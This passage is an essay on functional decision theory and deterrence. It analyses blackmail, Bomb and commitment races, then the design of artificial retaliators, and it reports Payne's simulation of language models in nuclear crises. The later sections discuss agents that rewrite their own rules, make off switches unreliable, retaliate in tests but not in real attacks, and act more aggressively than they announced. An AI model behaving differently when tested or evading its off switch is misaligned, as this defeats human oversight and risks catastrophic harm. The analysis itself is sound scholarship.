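FDT recommends taking one box and smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two cases differently because the predictor works out what the agent's way of deciding will lead her to do, and the lesion does not. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who imagines 6288 + 1048 having a different sum has to imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happened to be pink, their colours would not be related in this way, because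 replacing one with a green calculator would leave the other pink.

An FDT agent therefore regards her choice as the result of a calculation that a good predictor also carries out or models. She compares her options by asking what would happen if the calculation had one result or another everywhere it occurs.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the three theories as three ways of calculating expected utility. Let *U* be utility, *D* the agent's decision, *O* what she has observed and *R* the rule by which she decides. The expression "do" means that one imagines setting something from outside and lets only its effects change. The agent then maximizes one of these:

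- EDT: E(*U* | *D* = *d*, *O* = *o*)
- CDT: E(*U* | do(*D* = *d*), *O* = *o*)
- FDT: E(*U* | do(*R* = *ρ*))

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, the agent imagines changing her decision rule instead of her act, and she counts the logical as well as the physical effects of the change. Second, the formula leaves out *O*, so she does not narrow her calculation to the situation she has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call this second feature updatelessness and show that the two features matter in different cases. Logical effects explain why an FDT agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of herself. Updatelessness explains why she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. An updateless causal theory would give the same advice in that case.

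Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box, although many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. A failed threat is like these cases, because the defender can see what the attacker has done.

### Choosing a policy from the earlier standpoint

A policy assigns an act to each observation an agent might make. Updateless choice means following the policy that had the highest expected utility before the agent observed anything. She still responds to evidence, because the best policy often prescribes different acts for different observations.

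MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubted that one should act as one would have committed oneself to act. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He argued that if she chooses by her earlier expectations, she should take the avocado. Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replied that the best policy, even by those earlier expectations, is to eat whichever one she finds tastes better. Choosing a policy by earlier expectations and choosing an act by current ones lead to different actions only when something else, such as a predictor's behaviour, depends on what the agent would do after making a given observation.

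Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of FDT, but in that paper he gave up his defence of retaliation. FDT more closely resembles his earlier theory. MacIntosh objected to that theory on the grounds that the best disposition to have changes after the attack. An updateless defender can reply that she still evaluates her policy by the expectations she had before the attack. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks she should use what she has learned since.

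Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts also require an earlier step, such as forming an intention or adopting a plan. An updateless defender would have reason to retaliate even if she had never thought about nuclear war or threatened anybody, provided that the attacker had forecast what she would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. This is close to the inheritance claim and open to the same objection. They say that the argument gets its force from another argument, that FDT agents end up with more of what they want.

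### A forecast of the defender's choice

Suppose the attacker forecasts whether the defender would retaliate, and that his forecast is right with probability *r*. If he expects retaliation, he attacks with probability 0.05, and otherwise with probability 0.5. The two policies are worth

retaliating: −5.5*r* − 55(1 − *r*)

refraining: −50*r* − 5(1 − *r*).

The last term is small because an attacker who wrongly expects the defender to retaliate is usually deterred.

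| Accuracy of the forecast | Policy of retaliating | Policy of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −30.25 | −27.5 |
| 0.7 | −20.35 | −36.5 |
| 0.9 | −10.45 | −45.5 |
| 1 | −5.5 | −50 |

The two policies are equally good when *r* is about 0.53, so the attacker's predictions need to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss for the policy of retaliating to be better. If retaliating cost the defender as much again as the attack, *r* would have to be above 0.70. If the attacker is 90 per cent accurate, the policy of retaliating is better for any extra cost below about 379, compared with 900 when the forecast is perfect.

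After the attack, a defender who follows FDT still compares the expected values of the two policies. With an accuracy of 0.9, these are −10.45 for retaliating and −45.5 for not retaliating, so she retaliates, although this leaves her at −110 instead of −100. A causal theorist compares only −110 with −100 and does not retaliate.

The calculation assumes that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently, which requires the attacker to have reached it by modelling how she decides. MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well without this. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, a predictor could go by nationality. An attacker might likewise look at what governments of a certain kind have done in the past. He could be right nine times in ten, but the defender's own decision would make no difference to his forecast. Her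 policy would then not affect the chance of attack, and under FDT she should refrain. For the calculation to hold, the attacker must also have modelled what she would do after an attack, rather than what she says in peacetime, and he must act on his conclusion.

She may be unsure whether these conditions hold. Suppose she thinks the attacker might model her with 90% accuracy, and that if he doesn't, he attacks with probability 0.5 whatever her policy. Retaliating is then the better policy if the chance that he models her is above about one in eight.

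The attack itself is evidence about whether he modelled her. If her policy was to retaliate and she initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that he had modelled her, the attack should lower that chance to about 16 per cent, because he would probably not have attacked if he had. Under updateless choice, she must set this evidence aside when she decides whether to retaliate, and choose as though the chance were still 50 per cent, even if she believes that her decision almost certainly had no bearing on the attack.

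### Two agents who refuse to yield

The reasoning that leads an FDT agent to carry out her own threat also leads her to ignore other people's threats. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program once it starts. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

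Victims who follow CDT or EDT pay, because paying costs $1,000 and refusing would cost $1,000,000, and the blackmailer can count on this. A victim who follows FDT refuses even after receiving the letter, because people who would refuse seldom receive one. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from such people nine times in ten thousand, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. At error rates above one in a thousand, FDT recommends paying.

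An attacker might reason in the same way about the defender's threat. Suppose he values the outcomes as the attacker in the earlier game did. If he yields to threats, he attacks only when he expects no retaliation. If he ignores them, he always attacks. Each cell gives the attacker's value first and the defender's second.

| | She retaliates if attacked | She refrains |
|---|---|---|
| He yields to threats | 0, 0 | 10, −100 |
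| He ignores threats | −90, −110 | 10, −100 |

If the defender can foresee that the attacker will ignore her threats, a policy of retaliating would only lower her payoff from −100 to −110, so she has no reason to adopt it. The attacker then gets 10 instead of 0, so, like the blackmail victim, he has a reason to ignore threats. But if he can foresee that she will retaliate against any attack, he does better to stay at home, which gives her a reason to be inflexible too.

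Each wants to settle on a policy first and leave the other to adapt, which creates a commitment race. If both commit before learning what the other has done, he attacks, she retaliates, and each gets the worst outcome in the table. Being quicker or cleverer does not necessarily help, because committing earlier means knowing less about the other.

In this example, the defender has more reason to commit herself than the attacker has. If she would otherwise certainly be attacked, committing herself to retaliate is worthwhile if there is more than a one in eleven chance that the attacker will adapt. If he would otherwise stay at home, committing himself to attack is worthwhile only if there is more than a 90 per cent chance that she will adapt. Of the hundred possible attackers, forty-five were open to deterrence, and the original threat remains worth making unless nearly nine in ten of these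 ignore threats.

Gauthier suggested that fully rational people might resist threats, and FDT explains why doing so can benefit them. But FDT doesn't support resisting every threat. An attacker who ignores a defender's commitment to retaliate, for example, loses 90. The theory distinguishes threats made for protection from threats made for extortion only by the payoffs and by who is responding to whom.

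In a commitment race, it is unclear who is responding to whom. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that once predictors consider what agents would do in situations that may never arise, decision theory turns into game theory. The table supports this, since it has two equilibria, one in which he yields and she retaliates, and one in which he ignores threats and she refrains. These correspond to the two equilibria that Selten's test was meant to decide between, and FDT has no generally accepted way to choose one.

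### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she expected the agent to take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

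FDT recommends taking Left. Someone whose procedure leads her to take Left will almost certainly find no bomb there and save $100. Judged beforehand, saving $100 is worth a one in a trillion trillion chance of death unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But in this case the agent can already see the bomb in Left.

MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that an agent who is certain what each of her options will bring should take the one with the highest utility. FDT violates this principle in Bomb, and also after a failed threat if the defender is certain that retaliating will bring −110 and not retaliating −100. Retaliating seems less absurd than taking Left, because she loses only 10. But a supporter of FDT who thinks she should retaliate because the policy was a good gamble has the same reason to take Left. Anyone who finds Left unacceptable, or who thinks that Parfit's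 captive should give up the coconut, needs a different reason for retaliating.

Demski replied that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. Bomb gives the predictor's error rate, so it implies a range of cases, and in nearly all of them people who would take Left keep their $100. Taking Left is therefore best by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill was not persuaded that a choice should be judged by how the agent does in worlds she knows she is not in.

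Another reply, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, is that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it isn't. FDT then recommends that an agent who sees a bomb pay $100 and live. Likewise, FDT would not require the defender to retaliate if the attacker had modelled only her peacetime conduct. The objection still holds if the predictor modelled what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, as a 2026 restatement of the case stipulates.

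*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by stressing that these problems assume subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the prediction is irrelevant to what one should expect beforehand. It is a weaker answer to MacAskill, who accepts that the predictor is almost always right and asks what to do when she has been wrong.

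Some proponents add that the agent can't rule out being the predictor's simulation, in which case choosing Left would keep the bomb out of the real agent's box. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, answers that one can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so anyone who is conscious knows she is real. He also notes that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happened to the original. This second objection has less force in deterrence cases, where the defender cares about her country and might accept a loss in a simulation to protect the real country.

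### Whether the theory gives definite answers

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never be in such a position again. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since not facing blackmail is no longer one of her options. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

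Schwarz also points out that an act's value under FDT depends largely on cases in which nobody performs it. A policy of refusing blackmail is advantageous because one seldom has to refuse. Similarly, with an accuracy of 0.9, a defender whose policy is to retaliate is attacked only 9.5 per cent of the time. In the other 90.5 per cent of the cases included in her figure of −10.45, she is not attacked and does nothing. He regards this as a reason not to describe FDT as a theory of what would happen if one acted in a certain way.

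A further difficulty is that the agent has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, because the output of her procedure for a given problem is a mathematical fact. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If she supposes that the procedure recommends refraining when it really recommends retaliating, it follows both that the attacker attacks and that he doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproven claims, some of which must be false, and that people manage to think about how others predict them.

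MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two do the same sums depends on whether people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers instead of negative ones. If he is right, it would be unclear whether the attacker has modelled the defender's decision or only found something correlated with it. FDT tells her to retaliate in the first case and refrain in the second.

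Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT gives no verdict in any case until someone fills these gaps. Demski had already replied to MacAskill that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because FDT was meant to cover a family of theories. Updateless choice is clearer when there is only one agent and the probabilities are given, since she picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The calculation with *r* fits this description, but only because it stipulates how the attacker's forecast varies with her policy. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that FDT may be poorly defined and argues that well-defined variants can serve the same purpose.

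### Who does better

Yudkowsky and Soares think the strongest argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. Like the earlier argument from success, this depends on when one starts counting utility. Schwarz makes this point about blackmail, where a victim who follows CDT does much better than one who follows FDT once the letter has arrived.

Schwarz allows that, over a whole lifetime, purely selfish people might do better with FDT in a world like this one. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had the three theories compete in an evolutionary simulation and reported that FDT performed well. But such results depend on the environment. For example, someone might reward people for following CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem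 at hand. They admit they cannot yet define fairness precisely. A causal theorist can add that Newcomb's problem isn't fair by this standard, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

Schwarz's case Procreation is meant to show that FDT can make its followers worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So under FDT he should have children, although he already exists and his choice cannot change that. Gauthier's theories do not have this result, because they take into account only the agent's own dispositions, while FDT takes into account everyone who shares the agent's procedure. Under FDT, a defender deciding whether to retaliate would treat her decision as the output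 of a shared procedure. If she cared about other countries, she would have to count the attacks on them that this decision would prevent.

Schwarz suggests instead building agents who follow CDT but have a vengeful streak, which would protect them from blackmail without a new theory of choice. The defender could use the same remedy, but she would need new values, as in MacIntosh's proposal.

MacAskill's alternative, which he calls global causal decision theory, keeps her values and judges people and acts separately by causal standards. For the defender, this leads to the same two verdicts that Lewis and Parfit reached. Bentham's Bulldog likewise accepts that it may be better to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, but denies that this makes refusing rational.

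*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), whose title refers to the online forum where much of this work appeared, defends such acts without claiming that they are rational. It proposes that people commit themselves now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. This generalises precommitting against blackmail, which everyone agrees would be worthwhile. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and a separate theory would cover how people should bind themselves to act irrationally. Its author does not personally prefer this framing, but thinks it makes the recommendations easier to accept. In Bomb, someone who had made the commitment would be terrified and would know that she was about to die for nothing, but would take Left out of loyalty to her past self.

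A defender who accepts this proposal has a causal reason to make the commitment if the attacker has not yet formed his forecast. After that, the commitment comes too late to affect this attack. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an agent who follows CDT would change how she decides future problems but not one already under way. FDT tells the defender to retaliate in either case. The essay holds that the difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody has predicted people's earlier selves accurately enough. But if forecasts of people are that inaccurate, an attacker's forecast may also not depend on the defender's choice in the way that FDT requires.

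## Whether to build artificial agents that keep costly commitments

So far the defender has needed either to have the disposition to retaliate already or to acquire it through resolve, re-education or a drug. The designer of an artificial agent can choose its disposition before it faces any decisions. Suppose the defender can build a software agent, put it in control of her weapons and let attackers see how it works. The original example excluded such machines because they spare her the later choice. Building one is a precommitment, which is rational even on the act-by-act view if the drawbacks are small enough.

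Lewis, Parfit, MacIntosh and Gauthier could all accept building an agent that retaliates after a threat fails, since each allows that it can be rational to arrange in advance for retaliation. They would still disagree about whether the agent acts rationally when it retaliates. That disagreement would make no practical difference if the agent simply retaliated automatically, but it matters if the agent reasons about its own choices and can change how it makes them.

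### Three ways to build a retaliator

The defender could build a trigger that fires whenever its sensors indicate an attack. A trigger avoids the puzzle because it involves no decision after the attack, but it also fires in circumstances that nobody foresaw, such as when retaliating would harm the defender far more than expected.

She could instead give the agent different aims from her own, as Schwarz suggested in proposing agents with a vengeful streak. Suppose the agent shares her values except that it gains a bonus from answering an attack. The bonus must exceed 10, or the agent will not retaliate and so will deter nobody. It must also stay below 110, or the agent will prefer an attack followed by revenge to peace, which would give it a reason to provoke wars. If retaliating cost her 900 instead of 10, the bonus would have to fall between 900 and 1,000.

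The third design keeps the defender's aims and changes how the agent decides, for example by making it updateless. Such an agent doesn't value revenge, but it makes all its decisions this way. It would also take the box with the bomb in MacAskill's case, if the predictor had modelled what it would do on seeing the bomb. And since an updateless agent doesn't need to have made a threat in order to retaliate, it might carry out retaliations that its owner had never decided to threaten.

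These designs behave differently if the agent can revise itself. An agent with the defender's original aims and a fixed rule to retaliate will delete the rule as soon as an attack comes if it judges changes to itself act by act, because deleting it leaves the agent at −100 instead of −110. This is Vorobej's objection to Gauthier as an engineering problem. An agent that wants revenge for its own sake has no reason to delete anything, as MacIntosh said of people who revise their preferences. Neither does an updateless agent, if it judges changes to itself by the same standard as its other acts.

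Even an agent that starts out choosing act by act has reason to turn itself into a retaliator before any attack, because it can see that attackers would leave a known retaliator alone. A designer who wants an agent that will never retaliate therefore has to control how it can modify itself, since making it choose act by act is not enough.

### The off switch

The defender may want a working off switch for her agent. But after an attack she will use it, because she prefers −100 to −110, and an attacker who knows about the switch will ignore the agent. She then faces the same puzzle about pressing the switch that she originally faced about retaliating.

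Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. This gives people a reason to hand such decisions to machines. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

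In the example, though, the defender does not have to give up all control. Any chance of retaliation above one in ten deters the attacker whose payoffs appeared earlier. If the other deterrable attackers are like him, an off switch that fails half the time deters them as well as no switch at all. The defender's expected utility is then −5.25, slightly better than the −5.5 she gets with no switch, because she sometimes avoids the loss from retaliating. She has to install the unreliable switch in advance and be unable to repair it during a crisis. The switch would also fail to stop half of any mistaken retaliations.

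Even a reliable off switch helps only if someone decides to press it. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

### Promises without an enforcer

Another, more ordinary reason to build agents that keep costly commitments is that other people will deal with them. Suppose a buyer's agent orders goods worth 100 to the buyer that cost the seller 40 to make. The agent and the seller agree on a price of 60, the seller has to deliver first, and no court will enforce payment. Once the goods arrive, the buyer only loses 60 by paying. A seller who knows that the agent chooses act by act will not deliver, so the buyer misses a gain of 40 and the seller a gain of 20. An agent that pays because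 it agreed to pay makes the trade possible. The buyer would want such an agent even if he accepted the act-by-act view himself.

Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of mistrust to be common because software agents may be able to deceive people and hide their actions, and because their owners can run them remotely and easily create or delete them. Like Gauthier's farmer who is about to retire to Florida, an agent that its owner can delete after one deal has no reputation to protect.

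Software may be able to make some commitments that people cannot. An AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas people cannot forget at will and may later leak what they learned. An agent can also act on complicated conditions, which helps when a contract cannot cover every contingency. Others may also be able to read an agent's code or run it on test cases before they deal with it.

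Gauthier's case for constrained maximization depended on how well people recognize one another's dispositions. In the earlier calculation, the two dispositions could have the same expected payoff, 0.4. If inspecting code let constrained agents recognize each other 95 per cent of the time and kept straightforward agents from deceiving them more than 5 per cent of the time, a constrained agent could expect about 0.48 and a straightforward one 0.35.

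Testing could give an act-by-act agent a reason to retaliate. Suppose the attacker runs a copy of the agent through a simulated attack and decides what to do from the result. An agent that sees an attack may not know whether it is the copy or the original. If it is the copy, retaliating lowers the chance of a real attack from 0.5 to 0.05, which reduces the expected loss by at least 45. If it is the original, retaliating adds 10 to the losses. An agent that cares about the country in both cases should therefore retaliate if it thinks the chance that it is in a test is more than about 18 per cent. But if it can recognize tests, it will do best to retaliate in them and refrain in a real attack, and the attacker will learn nothing useful.

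These advantages are still mostly theoretical. Hammond and colleagues say that having agents read one another's code has no practical applications yet. An owner can also show one program and run another, so Hammond and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods of proving which model someone trained or ran.

An agent's present disposition may also not last. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even a sincere signal of restraint may not reassure them, because new leaders may take office or current ones may change their aims. Similarly, a developer can undo an agent's commitments by retraining or replacing it, without the agent breaking its word. Patell and Guest also note that a penalty that looks large today may be small compared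 with what a much more powerful actor could later gain by breaking its commitment.

Patell and Guest distinguish commitments that make going back costly from measures that make it difficult or impossible. In the trading example, the buyer could leave the 60 with a third party until the goods arrive. The seller would then not need to know the agent's disposition, so this arrangement, where available, may be safer than building an agent that pays because it agreed to.

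### Threats and rigid commitments

An agent that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until he pays and works better if the criminal can commit to restoring the data afterward. They also suggest that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent, because an actor could attach a credible threat to a complicated set of demands. An agent might also use its commitments to shift risks or costs onto others.

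Being unable to adapt can also hurt the committed agent. Others can exploit it if it has bound itself to cooperate in a fixed way. Hammond and colleagues give the light-hearted example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people blame for its bankruptcy. If several parties bind themselves to incompatible courses of action, they may end up in a commitment race. In a large network, a few agents' commitments could trigger those of many others.

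During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built an automated retaliation system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders could no longer order one. Hammond and colleagues point out that once something had triggered it, there would have been little chance to stop it. Perimeter addressed the problem that an attack might kill the people who would have to retaliate. The defender in the example would need a machine for a different reason, because she survives the attack but would choose not to retaliate.

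Hammond and colleagues recommend deciding in which areas agents may make binding commitments and keeping humans involved where the stakes are high, as existing efforts to keep AI out of the nuclear chain of command do. They also call for research on agents that can renegotiate their commitments. They favour building trust through shared norms and reputation, which could support cooperation without giving everyone a commitment device. An agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards.

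### What false alarms cost

The figure of −5.5 assumes that the agent retaliates only after a real attack. Suppose it also retaliates by mistake in some fraction *e* of the cases in which nobody attacks. A mistaken strike might provoke the war it was meant to prevent, so let it cost the defender as much as an attack followed by retaliation. If that loss is *L*, the threat is worth

−*L*(0.05 + 0.95*e*).

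With *L* at 110, a false alarm in 1 per cent of peaceful cases adds 1.045 to the expected loss (0.95 × 0.01 × 110), which lowers the value of the threat from −5.5 to about −6.5. This is still far better than the −50 expected from making no threat. The result changes if retaliating harms the defender much more.

| Loss if the agent retaliates | Value with no false alarms | Value with 1% false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate at which the threat pays |
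|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −5.5 | −6.5 | 43% |
| 500 | −25 | −29.8 | 5.3% |
| 900 | −45 | −53.6 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | −50 | −59.5 | none |

If the loss is 1,000, making the threat is only as good as making none, and any chance of a false alarm makes it the worse choice. The threats that would be most disastrous to carry out therefore need the most reliable machines, and nuclear retaliation may well be among them.

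The false-alarm rate also has to cover the same period as the chances of attack. Suppose the chances of attack, 0.5 and 0.05, are for fifty years, while the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent a year. Over fifty peaceful years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39 per cent. The threat is then worth about −46.8 with a loss of 110, hardly better than no threat, and about −213 with a loss of 500.

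Missing a real attack is much less serious than raising a false alarm. A system that catches every attack but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of peaceful cases gives the defender a payoff of −6.5. One that misses half of all attacks but raises a false alarm in only 0.1 per cent of peaceful cases gives her about −5.35, because an even chance of retaliation still deters attackers like the one in the earlier table. A designer who cares only about the defender should therefore accept many missed attacks to avoid a few false alarms. But a designer who wants the threat to look as frightening as possible has the opposite incentive.

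These calculations leave out harm to third parties and to people in the attacking country, unless the defender cares about them. With a loss of 110 and false alarms in 1 per cent of peaceful cases, the agent retaliates about 6 per cent of the time and leaves the defender about 43.5 better off than she would be with no threat. If each retaliation harmed other people by more than about 730 on the same scale, their expected loss would exceed her gain, ignoring any effect on them of the attacks the threat prevents. Retaliation after a false alarm would harm people in a country that had attacked nobody.

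### A rule that allows promises but not threats

Under Gauthier's revised test, an agent should keep an assurance that has worked and abandon a threat that has failed. A designer might turn this into a rule and build only agents that keep promises and do not carry out threats.

One way to apply such a rule is through renegotiation, with the agent dropping a commitment whenever the party it concerns agrees to release the agent. The seller who has delivered his goods will not release the buyer's agent from paying 60. An attacker will release the defender's agent from retaliating, since he then gets 10 instead of −90, and the defender also ends up 10 better off. The agent would therefore keep its promises and drop its threats without having to tell them apart.

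The rule would still allow some harmful commitments. A ransomware victim who has paid will hold the criminal's agent to its promise to restore his data, so an agent that reliably keeps promises is useful to an extortionist. Firms might promise one another to keep prices high. They would have no reason to release each other from these promises, and their customers would have no say. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a separate kind of failure because people often do not want agents in a market to cooperate.

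A commitment to defend an ally is both a promise to the ally and a threat to potential attackers. An attacker would release the defender from it, but the ally might not. If the rule follows the ally's wishes, a defender could make any threat binding by first promising a friend to carry it out. If it follows the attacker's wishes, alliances are worthless under the rule.

It would also rule out threats that do much good when they work, such as those that protect a small country with no ally. Policies of refusal are harder to classify because they are not clearly threats or promises. Hammond and colleagues mention a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which might sacrifice some lives but save more in the long run, and a seller who turns down low offers, hoping for better ones. They conclude that even for human commitments, it is not always obvious which kinds are desirable.

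The designer's own interests do not support the rule as it stands. In Gauthier's harvest example, where the burden is uncertain, the farmer could expect to gain from an unconditional promise, but his test excused her from keeping it if she was unlucky. Someone designing an agent for her would want it to keep the promise even then, because the designer chooses before anyone knows how the season will turn out. The same reasoning favours an agent that carries out threats. A rule that treats promises and threats differently therefore needs another justification, such as preventing harm to other people. Parfit points out that threat-fulfilling could benefit each person and still leave everyone worse off. This suggests that such a rule would have to be shared, since a defender who adopted it alone would give up her protection.

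### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The calculations assume that designers can give an agent a definite disposition and that others can recognize it. Developers of large language models train them on large amounts of human writing and then observe how they behave, rather than setting their dispositions directly. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises. Newer models have since appeared.

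Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every game two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from thirty options that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright.

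The models took 268 actions at or above the level of nuclear signalling, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of them. It de-escalated after 18 per cent of the actions that involved using nuclear weapons or something more extreme, though an appendix gives 4 out of 28, or 14 per cent, for these actions. The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them.

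Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The figures measure whether an opponent already in a confrontation backed down, while the defender wants to prevent an attack from starting, so they don't directly test the defender's threat. Backing down also meant losing territory under the game's rules, which may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

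The evidence on whether carrying out threats helps is mixed. Payne says that the few successful threats came from models that had already shown they would follow through. Yet opponents de-escalated after 29 per cent of conditional threats from Claude, which usually did at least what it had announced, and after 27 per cent of those from GPT-5.2, which often failed to follow through. Claude made only 34 such threats and GPT-5.2 made 241, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

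Finding an opponent credible did not necessarily make a model cautious. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other's credibility highly, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Payne suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict, but this rests on a single game. GPT-5.2 also rated its own copy as highly credible, yet it played itself for forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The GPT-5.2 copies expected restraint from each other, while the Claude copies expected escalation.

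The models' behaviour in calm conditions did not reliably predict how they acted under pressure. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, its actions were more aggressive than announced 70 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them against the other models. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent and used nuclear weapons in every one. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs because of its earlier restraint, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a strong but not absolute reluctance to escalate, though he says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

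The opponents in these games based their forecasts on past conduct, but conduct changed when the situation changed. An attacker who had tested an agent only in peacetime might make the same mistake about whether it would retaliate.

The games also included accidents. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that had acted knew it was a mistake. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear attack twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. The false-alarm calculation models a mistake as a strike with no prior escalation, whereas mistakes in the simulation made already dangerous choices worse.

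Payne's study does not include a controlled test of whether a model will carry out a failed threat when it has nothing further to gain. In such a test, a model would make a threat, its opponent would ignore it, and the model would then choose between carrying it out at a loss and doing nothing. In Payne's games, escalating could win territory and most games had turns left to play, so a model that carried out a threat usually had a forward-looking reason to do so.
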